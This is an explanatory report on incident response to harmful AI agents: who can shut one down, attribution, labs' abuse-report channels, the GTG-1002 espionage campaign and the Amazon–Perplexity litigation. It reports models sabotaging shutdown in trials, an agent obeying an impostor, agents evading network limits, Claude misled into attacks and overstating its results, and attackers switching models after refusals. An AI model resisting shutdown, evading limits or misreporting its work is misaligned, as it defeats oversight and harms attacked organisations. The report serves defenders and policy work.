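# Incident response between AI developers and affected organisations: who can shut down a misbehaving agent

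## Who can stop an AI agent, and what an affected organisation can see

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can act on other computer systems over many steps with little human direction. People use agents to write software, answer customers and gather information. Agents can also break into websites, run scams or swamp online services with requests, either on a criminal's orders or because somebody set a task badly. An affected organisation can defend itself as it would against a human intruder. It may also be able to ask the model's developer to cut the agent off, because the model that chooses the agent's next step often runs on the developer's servers.

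Suppose that at two in the morning an online platform's security team sees an agent trying one stolen password after another and reconnecting seconds after each block. The team wants to stop the agent itself as well as keep it off the platform, and needs to know whom to call.

### The parties behind one agent

Up to five parties besides the platform may be involved with the agent. The lab develops the model and usually also serves it to customers. A cloud reseller offers the model to customers who have accounts with the reseller. The harness maker supplies the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The operator is the person or company that starts the agent and gives it instructions and accounts. The host owns the machine the harness runs on, which may be a rented server or the operator's own laptop. One company can fill several of these roles. For example,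 a lab that sells a ready-made coding agent is also the harness maker.

The terminology is not settled. The software company Red Hat starts from the writer Birgitta Böckeler's formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, but notes that people also apply "harness" to products Red Hat would call runtimes. European law divides the field differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU AI Act's chain of model providers, system providers and deployers, which does not include the organisation that an agent attacks.

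The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes between an agent's model and its harness. When an agent is told to send an email, the model produces a request and the harness, which has access to the email account, sends the message. The two usually run on different firms' servers, and stopping one leaves the other running. Perez lists six places where somebody can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the harness's server, the model's servers, the processors beneath them and the electricity supply. A security team can make little use of the last two at night, because chip makers, regulators, data centres and utilities control them. The table groups the other controls by party and adds those of the reseller, the harness maker and the platform. The speeds are estimates based on how each control works, not measurements.

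| Party | What it can switch off | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The customer's account or key; in the extreme case, the model for everyone | Minutes once it knows the account; finding the account can take far longer | The harness, with actions the model has already requested; the operator may switch to another account or model |
| Cloud reseller | Its own customer's account or key | As for the lab | The harness; the same model at the lab and at other resellers |
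| Harness maker | The session or user account, if it runs the harness as a service; nothing directly, if users download it | Minutes for a hosted service; no immediate stop for downloaded copies | Downloaded copies; the operator's access to the model |
| Operator | The running process, the model key and the agent's logins elsewhere | Seconds, if the operator is awake and willing | Jobs the agent has started on other machines |
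| Host of the machine | The server | Minutes once its staff accept the report | The model; the harness, if the operator starts it again elsewhere |
| Platform | Its own logins and tokens, network access, the function under attack | Seconds to minutes | The whole agent, which can return by another route or turn to another target |

No control in the table reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping. Even if the platform calls a lab at two in the morning and gets the agent stopped, the platform still has a night's work finding stolen credentials and rebuilding machines.

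The operator has the most complete control over the agent, but is also the party the platform is least likely to know, and a criminal operator will not want to help. A lab's shutdown switch is attractive because it works without the operator's consent.

Stops of any kind seem to be uncommon. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Many of those entries concern deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, so the figure is a poor guide to agents. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, he found that the missing element was mostly technical capacity, whereas for informational and economic harms it was mostly legal authority.

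If the agent reads messages, the team could also try telling it to stop. This sometimes works because some agents obey people who have no authority over them. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In laboratory trials that Perez reviews, however, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs in order to finish a task. Those trials were contrived, and a benchmark of more ordinary situations put resistance to shutdown at about 16 percent. A security team can't rely on either behaviour, so a party that controls an account, a key or a machine has to stop the agent.

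### What the affected organisation sees, and what the lab sees

The platform's own logs record the network addresses that requests come from, the platform accounts the agent uses, the files it opens and the commands it runs. They also record request headers, the short lines a program sends to identify itself to a website. Thousands of varied, purposeful actions without a pause suggest an agent, and patterns in the commands may suggest a particular harness.

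The clues an affected organisation can see seldom lead to the lab. A network address points to the machine's host, or to a service the agent has put between itself and its target. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, describes agents that routed their activity through a web security service to get round limits on their internet access. A site they reached this way would see the service's address. Even with months of the service's records, the researchers could link only some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and they graded their evidence by confidence.

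A header is even weaker evidence, because the sender writes it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruding agent identifies itself as a version of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The entry does not establish that Anthropic sent the agent. The sender may have been an Anthropic customer, or anyone else who typed that name into a header.

The platform cannot see the model, the prompt (the operator's instructions) or the customer account that pays for the model's use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an agent broke into that AI platform in July 2026. The company reconstructed the intrusion in hours from more than 17,000 logged events and could suggest what sort of harness the attacker used. However, it could not tell which model was behind the attack, or whether that model ran at a lab or on the attacker's own machines.

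For each call to the model, the lab can log the input, output, time, session and account. The computer-security paper *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lab does not see the harness, the tools or what happened on the platform. To the lab, an agent that overloads a shop's servers by checking prices too often may look like a customer comparing prices.

An affected organisation therefore has to establish which agent, operator and lab are behind the activity it sees before it asks a lab to act. This is called attribution. A lab runs many sessions at once, and a request to "stop the agent that is attacking us" doesn't give it anything to search for. Sending the same request to every lab adds more searches without making any of them easier, and a hasty match could cut off an innocent customer. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already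 trace single incidents by combining logs, payment records and legal process, but they worry that agents will produce too many incidents for this approach. Even one such investigation is slow, which is a problem for a team with an intruder in its systems.

A platform can contain an intruding agent without the lab's help. Hugging Face did so without knowing whose agent it was, by closing the security hole, revoking credentials and rebuilding machines. A platform should take these steps first, because they are under its own control and are the fastest available to it. But they protect only that platform. The agent still has its model, its instructions and perhaps the credentials it stole, and only a party closer to its source, such as the lab, can keep it from the next target or preserve the records of who sent it.

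### Three kinds of agent

How much a lab can do depends on how the agent gets its model. In the simplest case, a customer's agent runs on one lab's service. Every step the agent takes passes through an account, and the lab can suspend that account or its key, which is called an account-level shutdown. Labs routinely use this control against people as well as agents. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it banned the ChatGPT accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). Blocking registrations matters because a banned customer can otherwise return under another name. If the customer bought access through a reseller, the reseller controls the account, and the lab may have to pass the report on.

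An agent is harder to stop when its harness sends requests to models from more than one company. The criminal group CyberCartel used Claude, SpaceX's Grok and a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in attacks on more than 400 Latin American institutions. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that when one model refused a step, the attackers moved to another. A ban at one lab would have much the same effect. National Law Review's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Target Company Websites* (2026) describes a single operator, rather than a gang, who used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, aimed agents at 1,200 sites and broke into over 100. The agent in the February 2026 case involving matplotlib, an open-source plotting library, also ran on several providers' models.

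Open-weight models are harder still to stop, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's servers. If the operator rents the model from a hosting company, that company can suspend the account, but the developer cannot. Chocron and colleagues name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples of such companies. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside company has a log of its use or a key to revoke, and only the operator, the host and the platform can still stop the agent. Defenders can also benefit from running a model privately. After the safety filters of commercial models blocked its analysis of the July attack, Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, and no data left its systems. An attacker can keep its prompts private in the same way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds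 that a system spread across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in a few data centres.

An internal agent is one that a lab runs itself for research, training or testing. It has no customer account, so an abuse team that searches customer accounts won't find it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July intrusion at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the lab used only internally. An internal agent is in principle the easiest kind to stop, because the lab is also the operator and often the host, but the lab first has to notice that the agent has got out or believe an outsider who reports it. Outside contractors can complicate this. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model breached another company's systems during a test after Irregular, a testing firm that works with Meta, accidentally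 gave it internet access.

### What a request to a lab needs

The call at two in the morning will get the agent stopped only if four conditions hold. The platform must identify the right lab and be able to reach it. The lab must be able to match the report to a workload, meaning a customer's session or one of its own training or test runs, and it must be able and willing to stop that workload.

The CyberCartel case suggests that reaching a lab can be difficult. Straiker, the security firm that uncovered the campaign, got its findings to Anthropic and SpaceX. By the time of the Tom's Hardware report, Anthropic had blocked the group and SpaceX was still working on it, but Straiker had not yet reached Moonshot. A shop or a public library would start from a worse position than Straiker, which had finished its research and had no intruder in its own systems.

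Matching depends on what the platform puts in its report. A network address helps little, because the lab sees the connection from the harness, not the connection to the target. Exact times help, as does any text the agent read on the platform, since that text may appear in the model's input. In Chocron and colleagues' method, an authorised party plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the lab to search a narrow window of its logs. They assume that labs keep such logs only for a limited time, so speed also matters.

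A lab's ability to stop an agent depends partly on how precisely it can target a shutdown. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access until 1 July. A lab can switch off an entire model, but no lab will do that to stop one agent on one platform, so it needs to find the specific account or run behind the agent.

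A lab's willingness to act is harder to judge from outside. A lab that suspends a paying customer at a stranger's request may be helping a competitor or an impostor, and Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who asks plausibly "can be commandeered as easily as halted". Some checking is therefore reasonable, even though it gives the agent more time to act. Perez also surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance instruments and found none that obliges the firms behind a shared deployment to cooperate. A platform that has found the right lab, reached it and supplied a report it can match may still have to rely on the lab's own rules about when to suspend a customer.

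## Abuse reports and account bans up to 2025

Internet companies have taken complaints from strangers since the 1990s, and the labs have largely copied the channels those companies built. An affected organisation can write to an abuse mailbox, look up a contact in a website's security file, report a software flaw or fill in a form about harmful content. The labs do not present any of these channels as a way to stop an agent mid-attack, although one or two might work for that. Labs banned accounts behind serious attacks in 2025, but in the most prominent case, an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, the lab found the accounts itself.

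### Channels open to outsiders

The abuse mailbox is the oldest channel. Crocker (1997), in *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions*, the technical standard RFC 2142, listed the email addresses an organisation on the internet should support. The abuse@ address is for complaints about "inappropriate public behaviour", security@ is for security matters, and noc@ reaches the people who run the network. Crocker was thinking of internet providers whose customers misbehave, so he required the abuse address to work at the provider's main domain even if the customer's machine has a longer domain name. He recommended an automatic acknowledgement but set no deadline for a human reply. He also warned that standard addresses would be easier to flood with junk mail.

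An abuse mailbox works best for complaints to the company that hosts the agent's machine, because that company can look up a customer from a network address. Google asks anyone who reports one of its rented servers for the source address, the time and the time zone, all of which the platform's logs should contain. It refers to a "prompt response" but doesn't give a number of hours. For its cloud services in general, Google also asks for full request headers and a log file. It prefers a separate report for each address, so an agent that changes its address after every block would leave the platform with many reports to file.

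Many websites publish a contact for reporting software flaws in a file called security.txt, kept at a fixed place on the site. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the file's format in 2022 as RFC 9116. OpenAI's file lists a disclosure mailbox and Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find flaws. xAI, which develops Grok, lists one mailbox for vulnerabilities and another for "model safety issues" such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules.

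A company with such a file usually also has a disclosure programme, which sets rules for people who report flaws, and often a bug bounty, which pays them. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, so a platform that reported an attack on a Friday night might not hear back until the following Wednesday. OpenAI might then refer the platform elsewhere, because the programme covers weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes problems with a model's prompts and responses, and asks people to send safety concerns to a separate mailbox with enough detail to replicate the issue. In September 2025 Anthropic described that mailbox as the place to report "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses" from Claude. A team could report a break-in there, but the people who read complaints about offensive answers might not recognise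 an emergency.

OpenAI's closest thing to an urgent reporting route is on its security page, where it asks people to report a security incident "immediately" in an encrypted message. OpenAI does not make clear whether this covers a break-in at another company by an agent running on an OpenAI model. It also requires senders to share their information unconditionally, which may be difficult for an organisation whose logs contain its customers' data.

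Forms for reporting content are the easiest route for a member of the public to find. Anyone can use OpenAI's *Report Content* form to report illegal material or a breach of the usage policies, its rules on what customers may do with its models. The form asks for the content's web address and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, the law it breaks. The reporter should get an acknowledgement, but OpenAI doesn't say when it will decide. OpenAI's list of reportable items includes conversations, shared links, customised chatbots, advertisements and forum posts. An agent that is guessing passwords produces none of these, so the platform it is attacking has no link to paste into the form.

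OpenAI's *AI phone support* describes phone lines in the United States, Canada and Australia that anyone can call without an account. An AI agent answers, and it cannot file a report, transfer the caller to a person or start an escalation. OpenAI directs callers reporting safety issues or policy violations to the web form or the reporting tool in its app.

Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* is for site owners and the public as well as users. A site owner can use it to keep pages out of Claude's web search, and anyone can report content that another user has shared. Anthropic gives no route for reporting live agent activity and no response time. It asks for proof of ownership, such as a domain registration record or an email address at the domain, before it blocks a web address from Claude's answers. In an emergency, the same check would take minutes and would reduce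 the risk of an impostor getting a customer cut off.

Under its 2025 usage policy, xAI took reports of violations through Grok itself or by email to its support address. The version in force since August 2026, which the company signs with its new name, SpaceXSI (2026), provides for suspending or terminating accounts that break the rules. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a removal process for anyone affected by intimate images made or shared without consent. The company can therefore handle complaints from people who have no account, but this process covers content rather than agents. Meta's usage policy for its open-weight Llama models gives an email address for reporting violations, but Meta has no account to suspend when somebody else runs a copy of Llama.

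xAI (2025) has given a reason for expecting little from outsiders' reports. Social media companies rely on users to tell them about new kinds of abuse, but the public sees much less of what people do with an AI model. That is a fair description of a conversation with a chatbot. It fits agents poorly, because the platform they attack sees actions that the lab does not, and its report may be the lab's best evidence.

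### From a report to a shutdown

If the platform's report reaches a person at the right lab, the lab's internal procedures determine what happens next. Labs publish little about these procedures, so the steps below are partly inferred from how agents call a model and from what companies disclose about their bans.

An analyst at the lab would probably start with the time. The platform's log records the second each password attempt arrived, and the model must have produced the instruction some time before that. A time zone mistake would send the analyst to the wrong sessions. Many other customers will have been active in the same minutes, so the analyst would next search the text of those sessions. The platform's domain name is a good search term because a model that directs an attack usually has to write the target's name into its commands. File names, error messages and the usernames the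 agent tried can narrow the search further. A network address helps only in the rare case where the harness contacts both the model and the platform directly from the same machine.

The analyst can use the access key from a matching session to identify the customer account. The analyst then has to decide whether the session is an attack. Companies hire security testers to break into their own systems, and a tester's commands look much like a criminal's. The platform can tell the difference because it knows whom it has authorised. A lab working from its own logs has to rely on what the operator says.

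Suspension is quick. Once the lab disables the key or account, the harness's next request returns an error. The analyst should also copy the logs before the lab deletes them on its normal schedule, since the affected organisation or the police may need them months later.

Finding linked accounts takes longer. The analyst can look for accounts that share payment details, a phone number or a network address with the first one, or that send nearly identical instructions. An operator with several accounts may switch to another after the first ban, so a lab has some reason to find them all before banning any. But waiting leaves the targets exposed, and the platform that reported the agent would want the account closed at once.

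This procedure depends on text that the provider may not have kept. Vertex AI is a Google Cloud service through which businesses use AI models. According to the September 2025 version of Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google logged prompts for this purpose only from customers who were on its standard terms and did not pay by invoice. Those customers could apply for an exemption, which would stop Google from storing any of their prompts. In July 2025, Google said it stored logged prompts for up to 30 days. Customers who pay by invoice are often larger businesses, so Google may not have logged prompts from some of the service's heaviest users. Without prompts, an analyst could use billing and usage records to show that an account was active during an attack, but not what the account was doing.

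Under the same policy, Google monitors Vertex AI customers only when they use Google's own models, although Vertex also resells models from other labs, including Claude. A platform cannot tell from its own logs which company sold the access, so even when it knows that the model is Claude, it may have to report the agent to both Anthropic and Google.

An access key is a string of characters that software sends with each request to a model, and anybody who copies it can use the account behind it. If an agent is using a stolen key, the name and payment details on the account will lead the analyst to another victim. The lab should still disable the key, because that stops the agent, but banning the whole account would interrupt that customer's legitimate work. When Google's cloud customers appeal against an abuse notice, Google asks whether somebody had compromised their project.

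An operator can also open a new account after a ban. OpenAI (2026) includes methods of evading suspensions and bans in a programme that rewards people for finding safety problems. Even if an operator does not evade a ban, it affects only one company's service. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. The operators of several of these accounts had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts, which OpenAI could not close.

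### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company went through most of these steps. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

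The attackers built a harness around Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The harness divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it.

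The deception let the attackers launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human team could have matched. Anthropic does not mention a complaint from any of the targets. It found the campaign through activity on its own service, where it could see many sessions together, while each target could see only the attack on its own systems.

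Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It has not published the date of the first ban or the number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long any one agent kept running. Even so, ten days is long compared with the speed of the attack. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude needed two to six hours to enter a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value. An agent that started when the investigation began could have finished either job on the first day, unless Anthropic banned its account first.

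During the same ten days, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also informed industry partners. It has not said how many organisations it contacted, how soon, or how. This matters because a ban could not remove the attackers from systems they had already entered. In the database example, the agent created a hidden user account for later access, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed such access on to other teams. A target that did not hear from Anthropic would have had to find the intruders itself. Anthropic's public account names no victims and includes no network addresses or other technical traces that organisations could search for in their own logs.

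Claude's errors probably made notification harder. The model often overstated what it had achieved, and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, and so did anyone reading the logs afterwards. If a lab warns every organisation that Claude reported breaching, some of the warnings will be false alarms, but checking each claim first delays the warnings to real victims. An organisation can often check quickly from its own logs whether it was breached, which is a reason to contact it early.

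This account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company could see only the use of Claude. It is still good evidence that a lab can find and ban a group of agents without outside help when their activity is heavy and sustained. It is weaker evidence for cases like the platform's, in which one agent tries passwords on one website. That agent may generate too little traffic to stand out among a lab's customers, so the lab is more likely to need the victim's report. Anthropic said that it was improving the classifiers that flag suspicious cyber activity and prototyping systems for earlier detection, but it did not announce a new channel for victims.

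### Reporting a flaw and stopping an agent

The most developed proposal of 2025 for reports from outsiders dealt with flaws in models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI was far behind software security in handling such reports. They proposed a standard form for describing flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. They also wanted labs to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to promise legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to researchers who act in good faith. Finally, they called for shared infrastructure to coordinate disclosure by passing each report to every company it concerns, because a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on another's.

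OpenAI moved some way in this direction in March 2026, when it began paying for reports of safety and abuse problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. The programme covers agents, so a researcher can report, for example, that text on a web page takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak private data. But OpenAI accepts such a report only if the attack works at least half the time. That is a sensible test for a flaw, since engineers have to reproduce the problem before they can fix it.

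A request to stop one running agent needs different evidence. The platform has to show that a specific series of actions happened, rather than that it would happen again. The model may not have a flaw, since a model that works as its developer intended can still carry out a careless instruction.

The two reports also require different work from the lab. It fixes a flaw by changing a model or product for all its customers, which may take weeks and does not require knowing who they are. To stop an agent, it has to search customers' sessions, identify one account and decide whether to suspend it, preferably within minutes. This raises privacy and contract questions that a flaw report can avoid. The shared infrastructure that Longpre and colleagues propose would help a researcher whose finding affects several labs, but it would be less useful to a platform that does not know which lab to ask.

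The two processes also treat publicity differently. OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities to keep the details private while it works on a fix, so that attackers cannot exploit them, but an organisation under attack may need to warn its users and other likely targets straight away. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, covers what the company will disclose about its own models' unexpected behaviour, but not how it will respond to reports from outside the company.

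One incident can call for both kinds of response. After GTG-1002, Anthropic closed the accounts, cutting off the agents that depended on them, and changed its classifiers to detect similar campaigns sooner. By the end of 2025, outsiders who reported a flaw to OpenAI could expect an acknowledgement within days. The same mailboxes and forms were available to an organisation dealing with an agent in its own systems, and proposals for a staffed urgent line came later.

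## Amazon and Perplexity: when the provider is known and refuses

Amazon knew that the agent using its store came from Perplexity, an AI search company, and it could write to Perplexity's chief executive. Amazon asked Perplexity to keep the agent out, Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued in November 2025. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but an appeals court suspended the order before it took effect and overturned it in August. A reduced version of the case was still going on in December 2026.

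Perplexity's agent was shopping for customers who had asked it to, which is much less serious than guessing passwords. The dispute still matters to platforms facing more harmful agents because it produced the first appellate decision on how computer-access laws apply to AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

### Requests, a block and a lawsuit

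In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. In the appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith explains how the Assistant shops. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The browser then makes the requests to Amazon.

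The Assistant relies on those instructions, so Perplexity could presumably keep it off Amazon by withholding them whenever the screenshots show an Amazon page. Perplexity would not have to close anyone's account, because Amazon only wanted it to keep all customers' agents off one website.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Rallies' *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*, an item from an investors' news feed, counts five warnings from November 2024 onwards. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules. Comet worked inside customers'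 logged-in accounts and, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, disguised itself as Chrome.

Amazon also tried to block the Assistant and at first succeeded. Rallies reports that Perplexity got round the block in August 2025. The appeal ruling more cautiously notes that the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string, the request header that identifies the browser.

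On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity's chief executive that the company had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and must immediately stop using Comet's agents in Amazon's stores (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in federal court in Northern California on 4 November. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bully tactic", according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

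### Whose permission an agent needs

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, but a private company can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, towards which it counted the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. It also sued under California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

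Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Power used Facebook to send promotional messages, with its users' permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power carried on, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable. On this reading of the case, a customer's permission is not enough once the platform has refused in writing. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the precedent to AI agents before Amazon's case.

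Amazon also had to connect the agent's actions to Perplexity. In a December 2025 court filing, summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passes through a customer's computer. It said that the customer asks for a product, but Perplexity's servers determine each step towards finding and buying it. Amazon said this made the Assistant different from an ordinary browser, which only displays the pages its user chooses.

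Beyond its legal claims, Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly. An Amazon account holds payment details, delivery addresses and past orders, and Amazon says it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's. If a site's operator cannot tell which visitors are agents, it cannot set rules for them or investigate when one goes wrong. Amazon made the same point in September 2026 about Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

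Perplexity answered that the customer has a right to use the account, chooses to switch on the Assistant and tells it what to buy. It compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card number at checkout, which nobody would describe as Apple entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity also had strong technical evidence. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's own expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

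Perplexity also said that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025. Its demand for identification could have served this aim, because by supplying the user-agent string, Perplexity would have helped Amazon block its product. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) describes Perplexity's warning that platforms could use a criminal law against any competing tool their users choose to install.

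Other groups worried about tools unrelated to shopping. The Knight Institute at Columbia University told the appeals court that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, which often rely on access that users give them voluntarily. If a platform's refusal made such a tool illegal, the platform could stop research into its own conduct.

### An order that never took effect

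Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is still undecided, on 9 March 2026. She had said at the hearing that it was a close call. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

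The injunction went further than any abuse report could. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access the protected parts of Amazon's site, and from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained and certify that it had complied. A provider can ignore a letter, but it risks penalties for contempt if it disobeys a court order. An injunction can also cover future accounts and new versions of the product, so Amazon would not have had to file a new complaint each time the agent returned.

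Amazon's earlier requests helped it in court even though Perplexity had refused them. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Chesney found irreparable harm partly because Perplexity had made clear it would carry on unless a court stopped it. On fairness, she pointed out that people could still use Comet on other websites, according to Courthouse News. A platform that keeps a record of its requests and asks only for protection of its own site will have a better case for an order.

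But Amazon had waited four months for the injunction after filing the suit, and it still got no relief. Chesney delayed the injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, which it did the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit then paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March. The court kept it on hold throughout the appeal.

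US courts can act faster in an emergency, issuing a temporary restraining order within days and occasionally within hours, but the platform still needs a lawyer, evidence and a defendant. It may also have to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order was wrong. Chesney did not require one from Amazon, but a small website could not count on the same.

### The appeal and the narrower case

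On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The panel, in an opinion by Smith, held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The customer used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

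The panel distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court there had assumed access without discussing it. It also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise using a shopping assistant. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

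EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision right both legally and technically. That seems fair for Comet on a customer's own computer, because the customer starts the task and only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. However, the panel ruled only on who accessed Amazon's site, so it never decided whether Amazon's refusal overrides a customer's permission. If the customer is the one accessing the site, Amazon's claims under these laws would be against its own shoppers, while Perplexity, which could switch the agent off for all of them, is probably not liable.

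A lab whose model directed a break-in might try the same defence, saying that it only received text and returned instructions while the operator's harness entered the victim's computers. The operator would have no customer's permission to rely on and, if found, would be an ordinary defendant under the CFAA. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the defence from the lab. Smith limited the ruling to the evidence before the court and left open whether a provider might control an agent closely enough to gain entry itself. He also said that the panel was not deciding other kinds of claim, such as negligence or another civil wrong.

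A platform that had suffered a break-in would at least have better evidence of harm than Amazon did, because stolen credentials and damaged servers would be easier to prove. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, and that it created security risks. The panel thought both arguments were weak. Amazon's expert had not fully reproduced the security problems, according to Perplexity, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

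On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, which it said had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, saying the decision left it unclear when the company behind an agent is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

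The appeal ruling did not affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. On the evening of 20 September it had begun to block Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms that Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the assistant could use passwords without seeing them.

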